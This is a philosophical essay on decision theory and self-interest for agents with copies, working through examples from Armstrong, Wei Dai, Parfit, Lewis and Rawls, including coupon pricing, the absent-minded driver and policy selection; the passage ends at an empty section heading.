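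In the second version, Dorothea takes medication that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random, and she expects both of Theodora's choices to be cooperative exactly as often as the medicated Dorothea cooperates. Her best plan is then to cooperate, because she can expect 2.9 if she always means to cooperate and 2.1 if she always means to defect. Cooper and colleagues' general method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, gives her credences without any model of simulations. Under one permitted choice of weights, she is 1/6 confident that she is Dorothea and 5/6 confident that she is Theodora.

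If she cares about Dorothea's sentence in both positions, cooperating is better by 1/6. But suppose she cares about her own sentence, whoever she is. If she is Dorothea, cooperating leaves her 2 worse off. If she is Theodora, she gets 2 more whenever she defects at least once, so cooperating leaves her 2 worse off in the 20% of cases where it makes a difference. With the same credences as before, cooperating is now worse by (1/6 × 2) + (5/6 × 0.2 × 2), or 2/3.

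### What the theorems prove

Cooper and colleagues can prove many results if they assume a shared utility function. Newcomb's problem illustrates their proofs. Aaronson notes that if a chooser takes one box with probability p, the predictor can fill box B with the same probability, so her expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars. This rises by $999,000 as p goes from 0 to 1. The increase is twice the causal advantage of taking one box, $499,500, because two choosers follow the same plan.

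More generally, if the agent uses thirding and shares the utility function, the causal advantage of an action is proportional to what she would gain by shifting her plan slightly towards it. No small shift improves the best plan, so she never has a causal reason to depart from it. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved this for problems involving only exact copies.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and twins whose behaviour depends on the agent's plan in other ways. Sometimes a fixed number of simulated choices can reproduce the dependence exactly, as in Dorothea's first case. If not, but the dependence is continuous, with no sudden jumps, it can be approximated more and more closely by adding simulations. Some plans that the causal rule accepts in these approximations then approach the best plans. If the dependence is also differentiable, with a definite rate of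 change at every point, the causal rule accepts the best plan itself without any approximation.

It may accept bad plans as well. These are some of Dorothea's options in the first version.

| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Her expected utility | Does the causal rule accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 36% | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 88% | 2.19 | Yes |
| 100% | 2.08 | No |

The rule accepts always defecting because a single simulation can't change the majority if the other two defect. It even accepts the worst plan, at 36%, because a very small shift makes as little difference at the bottom of a curve as at the top. Taylor similarly proves that causal reasoning with thirding accepts every best plan, but not that every plan it accepts is best.

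If the dependence is discontinuous, the rule may not accept the best plan. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it foresees even a tiny chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, leaving the bottle is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best plan is never to drink. But if she expects to follow that plan, she can be sure the wine is good, so she has a reason to drink it if she is the real agent. If she is the prediction, her choice doesn't matter, because the real agent won't drink anyway. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief can avoid this problem if it gives some credence to being an exact copy of the agent that exists, and none to being in situations that never arise.

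The theorems also require copies to be able to randomise independently. Suppose the agent can pay $1 to open one of two boxes. The predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't open, or in a random box if the simulation opens neither. If the agent and the simulation can toss separate coins, they should each pick a box at random, which is worth $0.50 on average. If they can't randomise independently, they will always make the same choice, so opening a box always loses $1 and the best plan is to open neither. But an agent who expects to open neither will think that each box has an even chance of containing $3, and will want to pay to open one.

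Concern can't fix either of these problems, because the agent already cares as much about the real agent's payoff as the real agent does.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver also doesn't know his position, but he collects the payoff himself: 0 for the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for driving past both. If he always does the same thing, the best he can get is 1. Suppose instead that he drives on with probability p at each exit. He should then expect

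4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

He has no reason to change this plan when he reaches an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first and 2/5 that he is at the second. Driving on from the first exit gives him a 1/3 chance of getting 4 and a 2/3 chance of getting 1, for an expected value of 2. Driving on from the second gives him 1. Driving on is therefore worth (3/5 × 2) + (2/5 × 1), or 1.6, and exiting is worth the same, 2/5 × 4. A halfer would be 2/3 confident that he was at the first exit and would value driving on at about 1.67 and exiting at about 1.33, so he would want to abandon the plan.

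To reason this way, the driver needs only ordinary concern for his own future. Whichever exit he is at, he is the man who will end up at home, in the motel or in the disastrous area.

Taylor uses one framework for this case and for Newcomb's problem, since both assign values to final states and involve an agent who doesn't know where he is. But having a utility function on final states only requires the driver to care about his own future payoff, while it requires the simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem to care about someone else's money.

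We can turn one case into the other without changing the numbers. Suppose the driver at the first exit is a simulation. If he drives on, a taxi company takes the real driver to the second exit, and if he turns off, it leaves the real driver in the disastrous area. Someone who cares about the real driver should still drive on with probability 2/3. But for an egoist, neither choice gains anything at the first exit, and turning off gains 3 at the second. Under the causal rule, he should turn off if there is any chance that he is at the second exit. Always turning off is therefore the only plan he can stick to, so the simulation turns off too and the real driver never gets home.

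## What does self-interest mean for someone who has copies?

The players in pallas's simulation game are identical, and each wants money only for herself. One commenter on *Simulation argument meets decision theory* called this a contradiction. If two players are physically identical, the commenter argued, it makes no sense to say they have different goals, so one can't want the original to have the money while another wants a copy to have it. On this view, a utility function should give a number to each possible history of the world, no matter who is valuing it. Players who shared such a function would agree about which histories were better, and none of them would be an egoist.

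The objection also casts doubt on the value of about 0.20 for "sim", which the player got by averaging the original's utility of 1 with the copies' 0.2. If these utilities belong to different people, it is unclear why she should average them.

Another commenter answered that the players do share one utility function, but that its value depends on both a world and a position:

- u("sim" world, original) = 1
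- u("sim" world, any copy) = 0.2
- u("not sim" world, original) = 0.9

All the players have this function, much as everyone on a train may want to get home although they live in different houses. The average is therefore what one player should expect for herself when she doesn't know her position, rather than a mixture of different people's utilities.

The player does need a common scale for comparing payoffs as the original with payoffs as a copy. Multiplying a person's utilities by ten doesn't change her choices, so if the copies had their own utility function, we could say that a copy gets 2 for "sim" and 1 for "not sim" instead of 0.2 and 0.1. "Sim" would then be worth (1 + 1,000 × 2) / 1,001, or about 2, and an evidential theorist would press it. To rule out this rescaling, the player has to be able to compare the positions herself, for instance by saying whether she would rather be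 the original with $1 or a copy with $2. Stating the payoffs in dollars helps only if a dollar is worth as much to her inside a simulation as outside. The causal argument for "sim" doesn't require this comparison, because "sim" has a higher payoff in each position on any scale.

If you accept utilities of this kind, you also have to accept that a complete record of the world may not determine how well things have gone for you. One commenter objected that such a utility function can't guide decisions, because you can't know its value even for the universe you are in. Someone replied that you only need its expected value over the positions you might occupy, but still wondered whether the result meant anything.

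Someone who allows only utilities for whole worlds has to accept the stranger conclusion that Dr Evil could care about Dr Evil, about Dup or about both, but that his fear that he himself was about to be tortured couldn't give him any further reason to act. A commenter concluded that this kind of egoism is incoherent in general, which seems too strong. If a man knew that the Force was about to torture either him or an identical man, but not both, he could surely hope that it was the other man, and it's hard to see what he would be confused about.

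### The price of a coupon

An egoist with this sort of utility function can value a world for each person in it. She may also have to think about worlds that don't contain her.

Armstrong returns to the machine that flips a coin and creates one person on heads or two on tails, in identical rooms. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and they will all make the same decision. What is the most that someone who cares only about herself should pay?

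He names the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, but they are otherwise identical. On heads, the machine is equally likely to create either of them. The table shows what buying at a price of £x is worth to Beauty. Snow White's table would be the same with the names swapped.

| World | Probability | Beauty is "physically selfish" | Beauty is "psychologically selfish" |
|---|---|---|---|
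| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

A physically selfish buyer gives no weight to a world in which the machine created someone else. A psychologically selfish buyer treats a lone Snow White as herself. Neither cares what Snow White gets on tails, when both women exist. The value of buying is therefore

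Physically selfish: ¼(−x) + ¼(0) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

Psychologically selfish: ¼(−x) + ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x

The physically selfish buyer should pay up to £2/3 for the coupon, and the psychologically selfish buyer up to £1/2. At 60p, buying it gives the physically selfish buyer an expected gain of 5p and the psychologically selfish buyer an expected loss of 10p. Both are egoists who agree about the coin, and their tables differ in only one entry.

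The 0 in that entry could be any number, because Beauty gets the same value whether or not Snow White buys the coupon, and so it drops out of the comparison. Using 0 doesn't mean that never existing is neutral for Beauty.

The two heads rows may not describe different possibilities. If there is no further fact about which individual exists, "only Beauty exists" and "only Snow White exists" describe the same world, and a buyer can't value them differently. She would then presumably pay £1/2, since the heads world contains someone with everything that she has. The physically selfish buyer needs some difference between the rows. It could be one of the non-qualitative truths that Schwarz discusses, or just a location, if the machine puts the lone person in one of two cells at random.

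### Asking a gnome

Armstrong originally gave £1/2 as the selfish price. Beluga, a forum user, made the case for £2/3 in the post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, and another user, lackofcheese, refined it in the comments.

Beluga imagines that each of the two cells contains a gnome, who is there before anyone tosses the coin. When a gnome sees a human in his cell, he takes on her goals and advises her about the coupon. On tails he is certain to see a human, and on heads he has an even chance of seeing one. By Bayes' theorem, a gnome who sees a human should give tails a probability of

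½ / (½ + ½ × ½) = 2/3

The gnome therefore tells a selfish human to pay up to £2/3. He exists however the coin lands, so he is only updating on something he has seen, which is much less contentious than updating on one's own existence. Beluga saw no reason why a selfish human should ignore the gnome's advice.

Lackofcheese added that the human should follow the gnome's advice only if she has no extra information and they want the same things in every possible world, including those where the gnome's cell is empty. Without this condition, the gnome gives copy-altruists bad advice, because he ignores what happens in the other cell when his own is empty. An egoist in cell B and her gnome both want money for whoever is in cell B. If the cell is empty, she doesn't exist and he has nobody to care about. His calculation is therefore the same as the physically selfish buyer's.

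Another commenter then changed the gnome so that he takes on the goals of the nearest human. If his own cell is empty, he now cares about the human next door, and his sum becomes ½ − x. Lackofcheese objected that the egoist in cell B doesn't care about a world without her, so this gnome doesn't share her goals. That's true if she is physically selfish, but a psychologically selfish buyer does care about the human next door in that world. So she has to settle the disputed entry in the table before she can choose a gnome to consult.

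The same thing happens if we try to build an egoist out of other attitudes. Armstrong says we can see a psychologically selfish buyer as an even mix of someone who values the other copy as much as herself and someone who is hostile to her. On tails, the friendly half values buying at 2 − 2x and the hostile half at 0, which averages to 1 − x, as it should. If only Snow White exists, the friendly half values her purchase at −x. If the hostile half is glad that Snow White has wasted her money, it values the purchase at +x, the average is 0, and we get the £2/3 buyer. If it treats a lone Snow White as herself, we get the £1/2 buyer.

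Beluga later played devil's advocate and argued for £1/2 as an imaginary egoist. The egoist says that if the coin had landed the other way, the person in her cell would have had no connection with her, and would have been no more "me" than the person in the other cell. The people in the cells have no shared past. She would pay in counterfactual mugging, because there the person who loses and the person who gains come from the same past self.

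Lackofcheese replied that she still doesn't know how the coin landed, so she has to decide how much weight to give each person she might turn out to be. I also worry about the egoist's premise, because the lack of a connection is a strange reason to treat a lone Snow White as oneself.

 

His main objection to the £1/2 buyer is that she would pay more if the gnome told her which cell she is in, even though the cell has no bearing on what the coupon pays. Suppose she learns that she is in cell B, and no longer counts a lone person in cell C as someone she could be. That leaves −x with probability ¼ and 1 − x with probability ½, so she now pays up to £2/3. The same holds if she learns that she is in cell C. If she would pay £2/3 whichever cell she turned out to be in, it's odd for her to stop at £1/2 beforehand.

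She can avoid this by continuing to count the person in the other cell as herself. A psychologically selfish buyer might reasonably say that a belief about a cell number doesn't make someone a stranger. But it is still odd that she cares about Snow White only in worlds where she herself doesn't exist, and gives Snow White's money no weight on tails, when Snow White is just as similar to her.

### Who counts as the same person?

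Armstrong links the two buyers to two theories of what makes someone the same person over time. On the bodily theory, we are our bodies, and we persist through some physical relation between a body at one time and a body at another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* associates this theory with Eric Olson. On the psychological theory, we persist because later people inherit our memories, intentions and character.

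Neither theory says that Snow White is Beauty. They have different bodies, and although Snow White is exactly like Beauty, she inherited nothing from her, because Beauty never existed in that world. The psychologically selfish buyer therefore has to go beyond the psychological theory and treat resemblance as enough. Armstrong uses the two kinds of selfishness as definitions, without relying on the theories that suggested them.

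Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory fits the £1/2 buyer better. Roughly, a later person is me if he continues me closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. If a teleporter destroys my body and builds a replica in Paris, the replica is me. If it builds the replica and leaves my body alone, I am still at home and the man in Paris is somebody else. If we extend this idea to other possible worlds, Beauty should count Snow White as herself in worlds where Snow White is the closest thing to her, but not in worlds where Beauty exists too. This explains the odd pattern in her concern, though it doesn't settle whom she should count as herself in a world with two Snow Whites and no Beauty, since they would be equally close.

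Al and his duplicate, unlike Beauty and Snow White, both remember Al's childhood. The closest case in the literature on personal identity is division, in which one person splits into two. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit argues that if the results are two people, they can't both be the original, but that the original's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. This relation, which he calls the R-relation, consists of mental continuity and connectedness. He concludes that identity isn't what matters in survival.

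If the R-relation is what matters, a person about to be copied has reason to care about both of the people who will continue her mental life, as she would care about her own future. Once they exist, they aren't R-related to each other, so neither has that reason to care about the other. The relation also has degrees, because memories fade and characters change. Parfit thinks that the notion of self-interest gives equal weight to every part of a person's life, so a weaker relation doesn't make it any less in someone's self-interest to save for old age. He thinks we also need a different notion, of what is best from a person's present point of view. By that standard, it need not be irrational to care less about a future self, or presumably a copy, who will have little in common with one's present self.

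David Lewis tried to keep the common-sense view that identity matters. He held that when a person divides, there were two people all along, who shared their early stages as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Parfit compares this to saying that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. He also objects that it doesn't save the common-sense view. Suppose one of the two people, C1, dies soon after the division, and the other, C2, lives for many years. Before the division, C1 has the relation that matters with someone who will live for years, but that person is C2 and not C1, so identity still doesn't seem to be what matters.

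Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers that before the division C1 can't want C1 in particular to survive. The shared stage does the thinking for both people, so any wish it has belongs to both. When they anticipate the division, they can want only that at least one of them survives (the weak desire) or that they all do (the strong desire). Lewis thinks the weak desire is the one that matters, because C2 clearly gets what matters in survival even though C1 dies and the strong desire is unsatisfied for both of them.

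He borrows a test from a novel by Justin Leiber. An insurance scheme records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. The person who died after the recording stays dead, so the scheme satisfies only the weak desire. If you would be fairly happy with it, or would object only to the new body, you mostly have the weak desire.

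Lewis's answer also shows where the objection to pallas's game goes wrong. Before copying, there is one thinker, who can't have separate selfish wishes on behalf of the original and a copy. There are many thinkers after copying, and although their wishes have the same content, each wish can be about the person who has it.

Philosophers still argue about whether shared stages make sense of ordinary ethics. Jacob Ross claims that cases of division force us to give up some basic intuitions of everyday ethics. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan (2023) replies that Ross hasn't shown that Lewis's view has counterintuitive ethical implications.

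### What each egoist should press

Suppose a player in the simulation game thinks of her choice as settling what every player does, and gives each of the 1,001 women who might exist an equal chance of being her. If everyone presses "sim", they all exist, and she expects about 0.20. If everyone presses "not sim", only the original exists.

A physically selfish player then has a 1 in 1,001 chance of getting 0.9, and otherwise she never exists. If she values never existing at 0, "not sim" is worth less than 0.001 to her. A psychologically selfish player counts the original as herself in any world where she doesn't exist, so "not sim" is worth 0.9 to her.

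The table adds the attitudes that Parfit's and Lewis's views suggest for X before the computer copies her. Lewis was writing about survival, so I adapt his two desires. I take the weak one as a wish for the best-off player to get as much as possible, and the strong one as the same wish for the worst-off player.

| What she wants | "Sim" | "Not sim" | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for her own body, with 0 if she never exists | about 0.20 | under 0.001 | "Sim" |
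| Money for herself, or for an exact copy if she never exists | about 0.20 | 0.9 | "Not sim" |
| Money for everyone who continues her, by sum | 201 | 0.9 | "Sim" |
| Money for everyone who continues her, by average | about 0.20 | 0.9 | "Not sim" |
| At least one of them to do well | 1 | 0.9 | "Sim" |
| All of them to do well | 0.2 | 0.9 | "Not sim" |

Each row describes a form of self-interest, and equal numbers of rows favor each button. Parfit's view is compatible with using either the sum or the average, because the claim that each successor matters doesn't settle whether a thousand of them matter a thousand times as much as one. Adding up the players' money looked like altruism when one of the players did it, but it may be an extension of ordinary prudence when X does it beforehand.

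As lackofcheese pointed out, the value of never existing matters once an agent can affect whether she exists, although it dropped out of the coupon case. In the version where a copy loses about 1,000 whichever button she presses, the physically selfish player would choose "not sim" because she would rather not exist.

The psychologically selfish player reaches the same figures as the evidential theorist for a different reason. The evidential theorist assumes that she exists and infers from "not sim" that she is the original, whereas the psychologically selfish player allows that she might never have existed and cares about the original anyway. A causal theorist at the computer can ignore all this, because her choice doesn't affect whether she exists.

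### Is one kind of self-interest the right one?

Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a well-defined or stable concept. He thinks we should infer a useful notion of identity from what an agent cares about, whereas philosophers usually start with a theory of identity and use it to work out whom a selfish person should care about. If he is right, the £2/3 buyer and the £1/2 buyer have different preferences but don't disagree about any fact. Those preferences coincide in everyday life because each of us normally has only one future self.

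This is a plausible account of where the concept came from. Armstrong notes that our ancestors never had to deal with duplication or merging, so evolution gave us no reliable intuitions about them. A person who wants to be comfortable tomorrow has never had to decide whether she would value a world containing a replica instead of her, so her wish probably doesn't already include an answer.

Some answers may still be better than others. People once agreed that herring and cod were fish but disagreed about whales, and there turned out to be good reasons not to count whales as fish. Similarly, a way of extending self-interest to copies may give wrong answers in cases where we already know what a selfish person should do, which would be a reason to reject it.

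Suppose a hundred exact copies exist whichever way a coin lands. On heads, ninety-nine of them find a red card and one finds a blue card. On tails, one finds a red card and ninety-nine find a blue card. A copy who finds a red card should surely pay up to 99p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, and a physically selfish copy does. But suppose a psychologically selfish copy counts only people in exactly her present state as herself, and averages their payoffs in each world. If the ticket costs £x, she gains £(1 − x) on heads and loses £x on tails, so she pays at most 50p, as if she had learned nothing from the card.

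She can get the right price by continuing to count the copies with blue cards. The average gain on heads is then 0.99(1 − x), the average loss on tails is 0.01x, and she breaks even at 99p. The same method kept the £1/2 buyer's price steady when she learned which cell she was in. So even someone who agrees with Armstrong that ordinary self-interest doesn't settle the matter has a good reason to reject the strict version of psychological selfishness. The looser version and physical selfishness both pass this test, although they still give different answers about the coupon.

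Dr Evil has the same reason to surrender whichever kind of egoist he chooses to be. He and Dup both exist whatever he does, and neither kind of egoist cares about a copy who exists alongside him.

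## What changes when the agent learns which copy it is, or can bind itself before copying?

Dr Evil has a selfish reason to surrender only as long as he might be Dup. Suppose the Philosophy Defense Force sent another message, only to the moon, telling the reader that he was Dr Evil. He would still know that Dup might be tortured, but he would know that he wouldn't be, and he could go on with his plans.

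Telling an agent which copy it is tests whether it was acting from uncertainty about that or from concern for the other copies. A self-interested agent stops giving weight to what the other copies receive once it knows that it isn't one of them, while a copy-altruist cares about them as much as before.

An agent who cares about his copy may still act like an egoist after learning which one he is. Suppose Dr Evil cares about Dup as much as he cares about himself. Once he learns that he is on the moon, he knows that surrendering won't help Dup, because the Force treats Dup according to what Dup does. On the causal rule he should carry on, as an egoist would. An evidential theorist who cared about Dup would surrender if that were still good evidence that Dup would surrender too. But Dr Evil has now read a message that Dup hasn't, so they are no longer in the same state of mind, and their choices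 may not match.

The simulation game shows the difference better. Suppose the screen now tells each player whether she is the original or a copy. Any copies will press "sim", which pays them 0.2 instead of 0.1. The table gives each button's value to the original under the evidential rule, before and after she reads the message.

| What she cares about | "Sim" before | "Not sim" before | "Sim" after | "Not sim" after |
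|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herself | about 0.20 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| All the players, by average | about 0.20 | 0.9 | about 0.20 | 0.9 |
| All the players, by sum | 201 | 0.9 | 201 | 0.9 |

Before the message, the egoist and the woman who cares about the average agree on every figure, and both press "not sim". Afterwards, the egoist presses "sim", but the other woman still presses "not sim" because a thousand badly paid copies would lower the average. The causal rule gives the same figures after the message, since the original knows that her button creates the copies.

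An evidential egoist would rather not read the message telling her who she is. Suppose each player finds it in a sealed envelope. If she opens hers, the original opened hers too, learned who she was and pressed "sim", so there are a thousand copies and she is probably one of them. She should expect about 0.20. If she leaves the envelope closed and presses "not sim", she is the original and gets 0.9. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.7 to avoid reading the message. A causal egoist presses "sim" whether or not she opens the envelope, so she has no reason to leave it closed.

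### One unit for me or two for the other copy

In Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, an egoist wants to control what she will do after she learns which copy she is. Researchers are about to copy her. One of the two copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. What should she want that copy to do?

Before the copying, she should want the choosing copy to give the pleasure away. If she has an even chance of being either copy, keeping the one unit is worth ½ × 1, or 0.5, to her, and giving the other copy two units is worth ½ × 2, or 1. She would reach the same conclusion if she followed Parfit and cared about both of the people who continue her mental life, since they would receive two units between them instead of one.

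The copy who gets the offer knows that she is the one choosing. She gains one unit of pleasure by keeping it and nothing by giving it away, so she keeps it. Both before and after the copying, she would say that she wanted as much pleasure as possible for herself, but before it she could still have become either person.

The earlier egoist therefore expects to lose half a unit because of her later selfishness, and she should be willing to give up as much as that to prevent it. Armstrong lists ways people bind themselves, such as making a public commitment, leaving money in escrow, or rewriting their own motives if they have access to them. She could leave a deposit that the chooser forfeits by keeping the pleasure. The deposit would have to be worth more than one unit to the chooser.

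Even a causal theorist can see the point of binding herself before the copying, because she is still one person then and her decision affects what both copies do. Being ignorant after the copying wouldn't give her the same reason. Suppose both copies have to answer before they learn whose answer counts. A causal egoist thinks that if her answer counts, she will bear the loss from any generosity, and if it doesn't, her answer makes no difference. So she answers "keep". An evidential egoist expects the other copy to answer as she does, so she answers "give".

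Armstrong makes a similar point with an imaginary brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. A causal theorist who already lives alongside the other agents has no reason to take the brand. But if the agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would want them all to take it.

An earlier self can't always bind the later ones. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty can commit herself to a plan for Monday and Tuesday, but on Monday she can't commit herself to anything for Tuesday, because she won't remember it. Armstrong assumes that agents can generally commit themselves to later decisions, but he makes an exception for selfish copies, whose preferences differ even if they are the same agent at different times.

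### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai asks how one could build a selfish agent at all, and describes three designs.

- The agent values only its own future perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward it observes, works in this way.
- The agent has fixed preferences about the world, which include a detailed description of the individual it is to care about.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

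We can apply each design to the copying example. I'll assume that the description in the second design fits both copies.

| Design | What it wants before copying | What the choosing copy does | Would it keep its own values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values its own perceptions | Give | Keeps | No |
| Values whoever fits a fixed description | Give | Gives | Yes |
| Stops caring about those with different observations | Give | Keeps | No |

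If the description fitted only the original, the two copies would still agree about what to do. Both would want the choosing copy to keep the pleasure if it was the original and to give it away if it wasn't. They would care about a particular individual, whereas an agent that values its own perceptions has indexical self-interest, meaning it cares about whichever copy it happens to be. The third design starts out caring about everyone but loses a little of that concern with each observation, and by the time one copy reads the offer, it no longer cares about the other.

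Wei Dai uses counterfactual mugging to show that the first and third designs would not keep their own values. Both kinds of agent refuse to pay the $100 after tails, because they no longer give weight to what would have happened on heads. Before the toss, each would have wanted to be an agent that pays, since that gives it an even chance of $1,000,000.

The fixed description avoids this, but Wei Dai doesn't think humans can work that way, because we aren't born with a detailed description of ourselves in our brains. A commenter replied that a brain doesn't need a description if it can point to itself. A memory address picks out the right data as long as it stays on the same computer, even if someone moves the whole machine. That seems a good account of ordinary selfishness. But if someone copies the machine, each copy of the address picks out data on its own machine, so we again have two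 egoists who want different things.

An agent of the third kind could protect its current values by turning them into a fixed description. Wei Dai suggests that a human might instead regard the change in her values as a mistake and return to her earlier values. If she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Wei Dai doesn't say which of these a person should do. The timing matters, because an egoist who fixes her values before the copying will give the pleasure away, while one who fixes them after reading the offer will keep it.

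### Choosing a policy

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't require an agent to bind itself in advance. The agent considers possible policies, each of which specifies what to do after any observation it might make. It works out what would happen if every copy followed each policy, picks the one with the best outcome, and sticks to it whatever it later learns. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says of someone who doesn't yet know which copy she is, "You're all your copies at once."

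An egoist who chooses a policy without knowing who she is may look much like an altruist. For example, suppose a machine tosses a coin and creates one person on heads and two on tails, and each person can buy Armstrong's coupon, which pays £1 on tails. The table shows how much different buyers value everyone buying at £x.

| What the buyer cares about | Value of everyone buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
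| All the copies, by sum | 1 − 1½x | £2/3 |
| Herself, if physically selfish | ½ − ¾x | £2/3 |
| All the copies, by average | ½ − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, if psychologically selfish | ½ − x | £1/2 |

The physically selfish buyer's figure is always half that of the woman who cares about the sum, so they buy at the same prices. The psychologically selfish buyer and the woman who cares about the average have the same figure. Armstrong concludes that each egoist should choose as the matching altruist does. So a selfish agent that doesn't know which copy it is can act as if it cared about the others, if it chooses for all the copies together.

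Armstrong admits that a causal theorist could object to treating the copies' decisions as linked. He suggests that selfish agents could think of linking their decisions as a deal that would benefit them all and that each would want the others to keep. This may not persuade a causal egoist, who could want everyone else to keep the deal but see no reason to keep it herself.

Choosing a policy can also give a different answer from the evidential rule. In an example I adapted from a forum discussion to involve copies, ten exact copies go to sleep in separate rooms. Researchers wake one at random and offer him two buttons. The red button gives him a mild electric shock and ends the experiment. The green button gives him a chocolate bar, but the researchers then wake the other nine and offer them the buttons too. For these nine, the red button does nothing and the green one gives a shock. The shock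 is as bad as the chocolate is good, and the copies all choose alike.

If an egoist chooses a policy before going to sleep, he should choose red. Red gives him a one in ten chance of a shock, for an expected loss of 0.1. Green gives him a one in ten chance of chocolate and a nine in ten chance of a shock, for an expected loss of 0.8. But if he waits until he is awake and then follows the evidential rule, he prefers green, even though he still doesn't know whether he was the first to wake up. If he presses red, he must be the only one awake, so he is certain to get a shock and lose 1. If he presses green, his expected loss is still only 0.8. Red looked better beforehand because he would probably have stayed asleep and avoided the shock.

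### Does learning one's position change what one wants?

Wei Dai asked Armstrong what a selfish woman should do when she learns which room she is in. Suppose the machine creates a woman in Room 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and another in Room 2 only if it lands tails. Someone tells the woman in Room 1 where she is and offers her a ticket for $x that pays $1 if the coin landed heads.

She might have planned for this before she knew her room. On tails, there is only an even chance that she is the woman in Room 1, so by Armstrong's method buying is worth

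½(1 − x) − ½(x/2) = ½ − ¾x

She plans to pay up to about $0.67. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, buying is worth

½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x

She will now pay only $0.50. Armstrong replied that telling a selfish agent her room changes what she wants as well as what she knows. On tails, she used to value the average of the two women's payoffs, but now she values only the payoff in Room 1. If she abandons her plan, someone may be able to take her money by trading with her before and after she learns her room.

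Wei Dai objected that this method gives absurd results in ordinary cases, using an example much like the red and blue cards. Researchers toss a coin, tell ninety-nine out of a hundred people how it landed, and tell the other person the opposite. Someone who hears "heads" should pay up to $0.99 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But if he counts only people who heard "heads" as people he might be, and still gives the coin even odds, he pays at most $0.50. Wei Dai added that someone who reasoned like this would learn only from evidence that ruled out a whole world, so he would never learn anything in an infinite universe where everything possible happens somewhere.

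Armstrong answered that the man can average over all hundred people, which gives the right price, as it did with the cards. If he counts only those who heard "heads", he has to take into account that people are much more likely to hear it when the coin lands heads.

That seems right, but it also casts doubt on what Armstrong said about Room 1. An agent who learns that she is in Room 1 is like Beauty learning that it is Monday. If she is a halfer, her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so she pays up to about $0.67, as she planned. If she is a thirder, it rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so she pays up to $0.50, also as planned. In neither case does she want anything new. The woman in Armstrong's calculation changes her mind only because she leaves the coin's odds unchanged while giving Room 1 all the weight that the two rooms shared before on tails.

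Updating in this way doesn't help in Wei Dai's copying example, because the choosing copy knows that the two units will go to someone else, and no change in its credences would give it a selfish reason to hand them over. Learning which copy it is can turn an egoist against an earlier plan if the plan requires one copy to lose so that another can gain. It need not have this effect if each copy receives only the results of its own choice and that choice doesn't affect who exists.

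### The veil of ignorance

Moral philosophers have also used ignorance of one's position to get impartial choices from self-interested people. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a self-interested chooser who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, knows everyone's desires and circumstances but doesn't know which of these people it is. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, sets out the calculation for a chooser deciding which society to join. If a society has n members, whose levels of well-being are u₁ to uₙ, and the chooser has an equal chance of being each of them, its prospects are

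(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ

This is the average level of well-being, so the chooser picks the society with the highest average, even without caring about anyone else in it. The player in the simulation game did the same calculation with 1,001 people. Harsanyi's chooser has the difficulty of comparing the satisfactions of people with different tastes, which the player avoids because copies have the same tastes.

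The people in Rawls's own thought experiment, the original position, know much less. A "veil of ignorance" hides their talents, social class and even their values from them, and they have to agree on principles of justice for their society. Rawls assumes they take no interest in one another's interests. He says this, combined with the veil, "achieves much the same purpose as benevolence", since it forces each of them to consider the good of everyone they might turn out to be.

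Rawls prefers this to assuming that they are benevolent, partly because he would then have to say how benevolent they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there is no clear answer to whether they should care half as much about others as about themselves, or a fifth as much. The same question arises about copies. In the simulation game, a player who valued the others' payoffs at more than about 0.35% of her own should have pressed "sim". Someone who relies only on ignorance doesn't need to choose such a figure, though she does need credences about who she is.

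Rawls argues that the people behind his veil would first secure equal basic liberties and then allow inequalities only if these benefited the worst off, rather than maximise the average. Suppose Wei Dai's choosing copy had a third option, which gave each copy half a unit. Harsanyi's chooser would still want the choosing copy to give the other copy two units, because the average would then be 1 instead of 0.5. Someone who cared most about the worst-off copy would want the equal split. The choice therefore depends on how the agent deals with risk, as well as on its self-interest and ignorance.

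The choice between average and sum also depends on who is behind the veil. Rawls says that the parties would prefer the average to the sum because they want to advance their own interests. But they know that they exist, whereas a physically selfish buyer of Armstrong's coupon allows for worlds in which she was never created. This is why her choices match those of someone who cares about the sum. Armstrong doubts whether a veil of ignorance can hide from people whether they exist. Rawls mentions a version in which all possible people take part, but he doesn't use it.

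### Keeping to the plan afterwards

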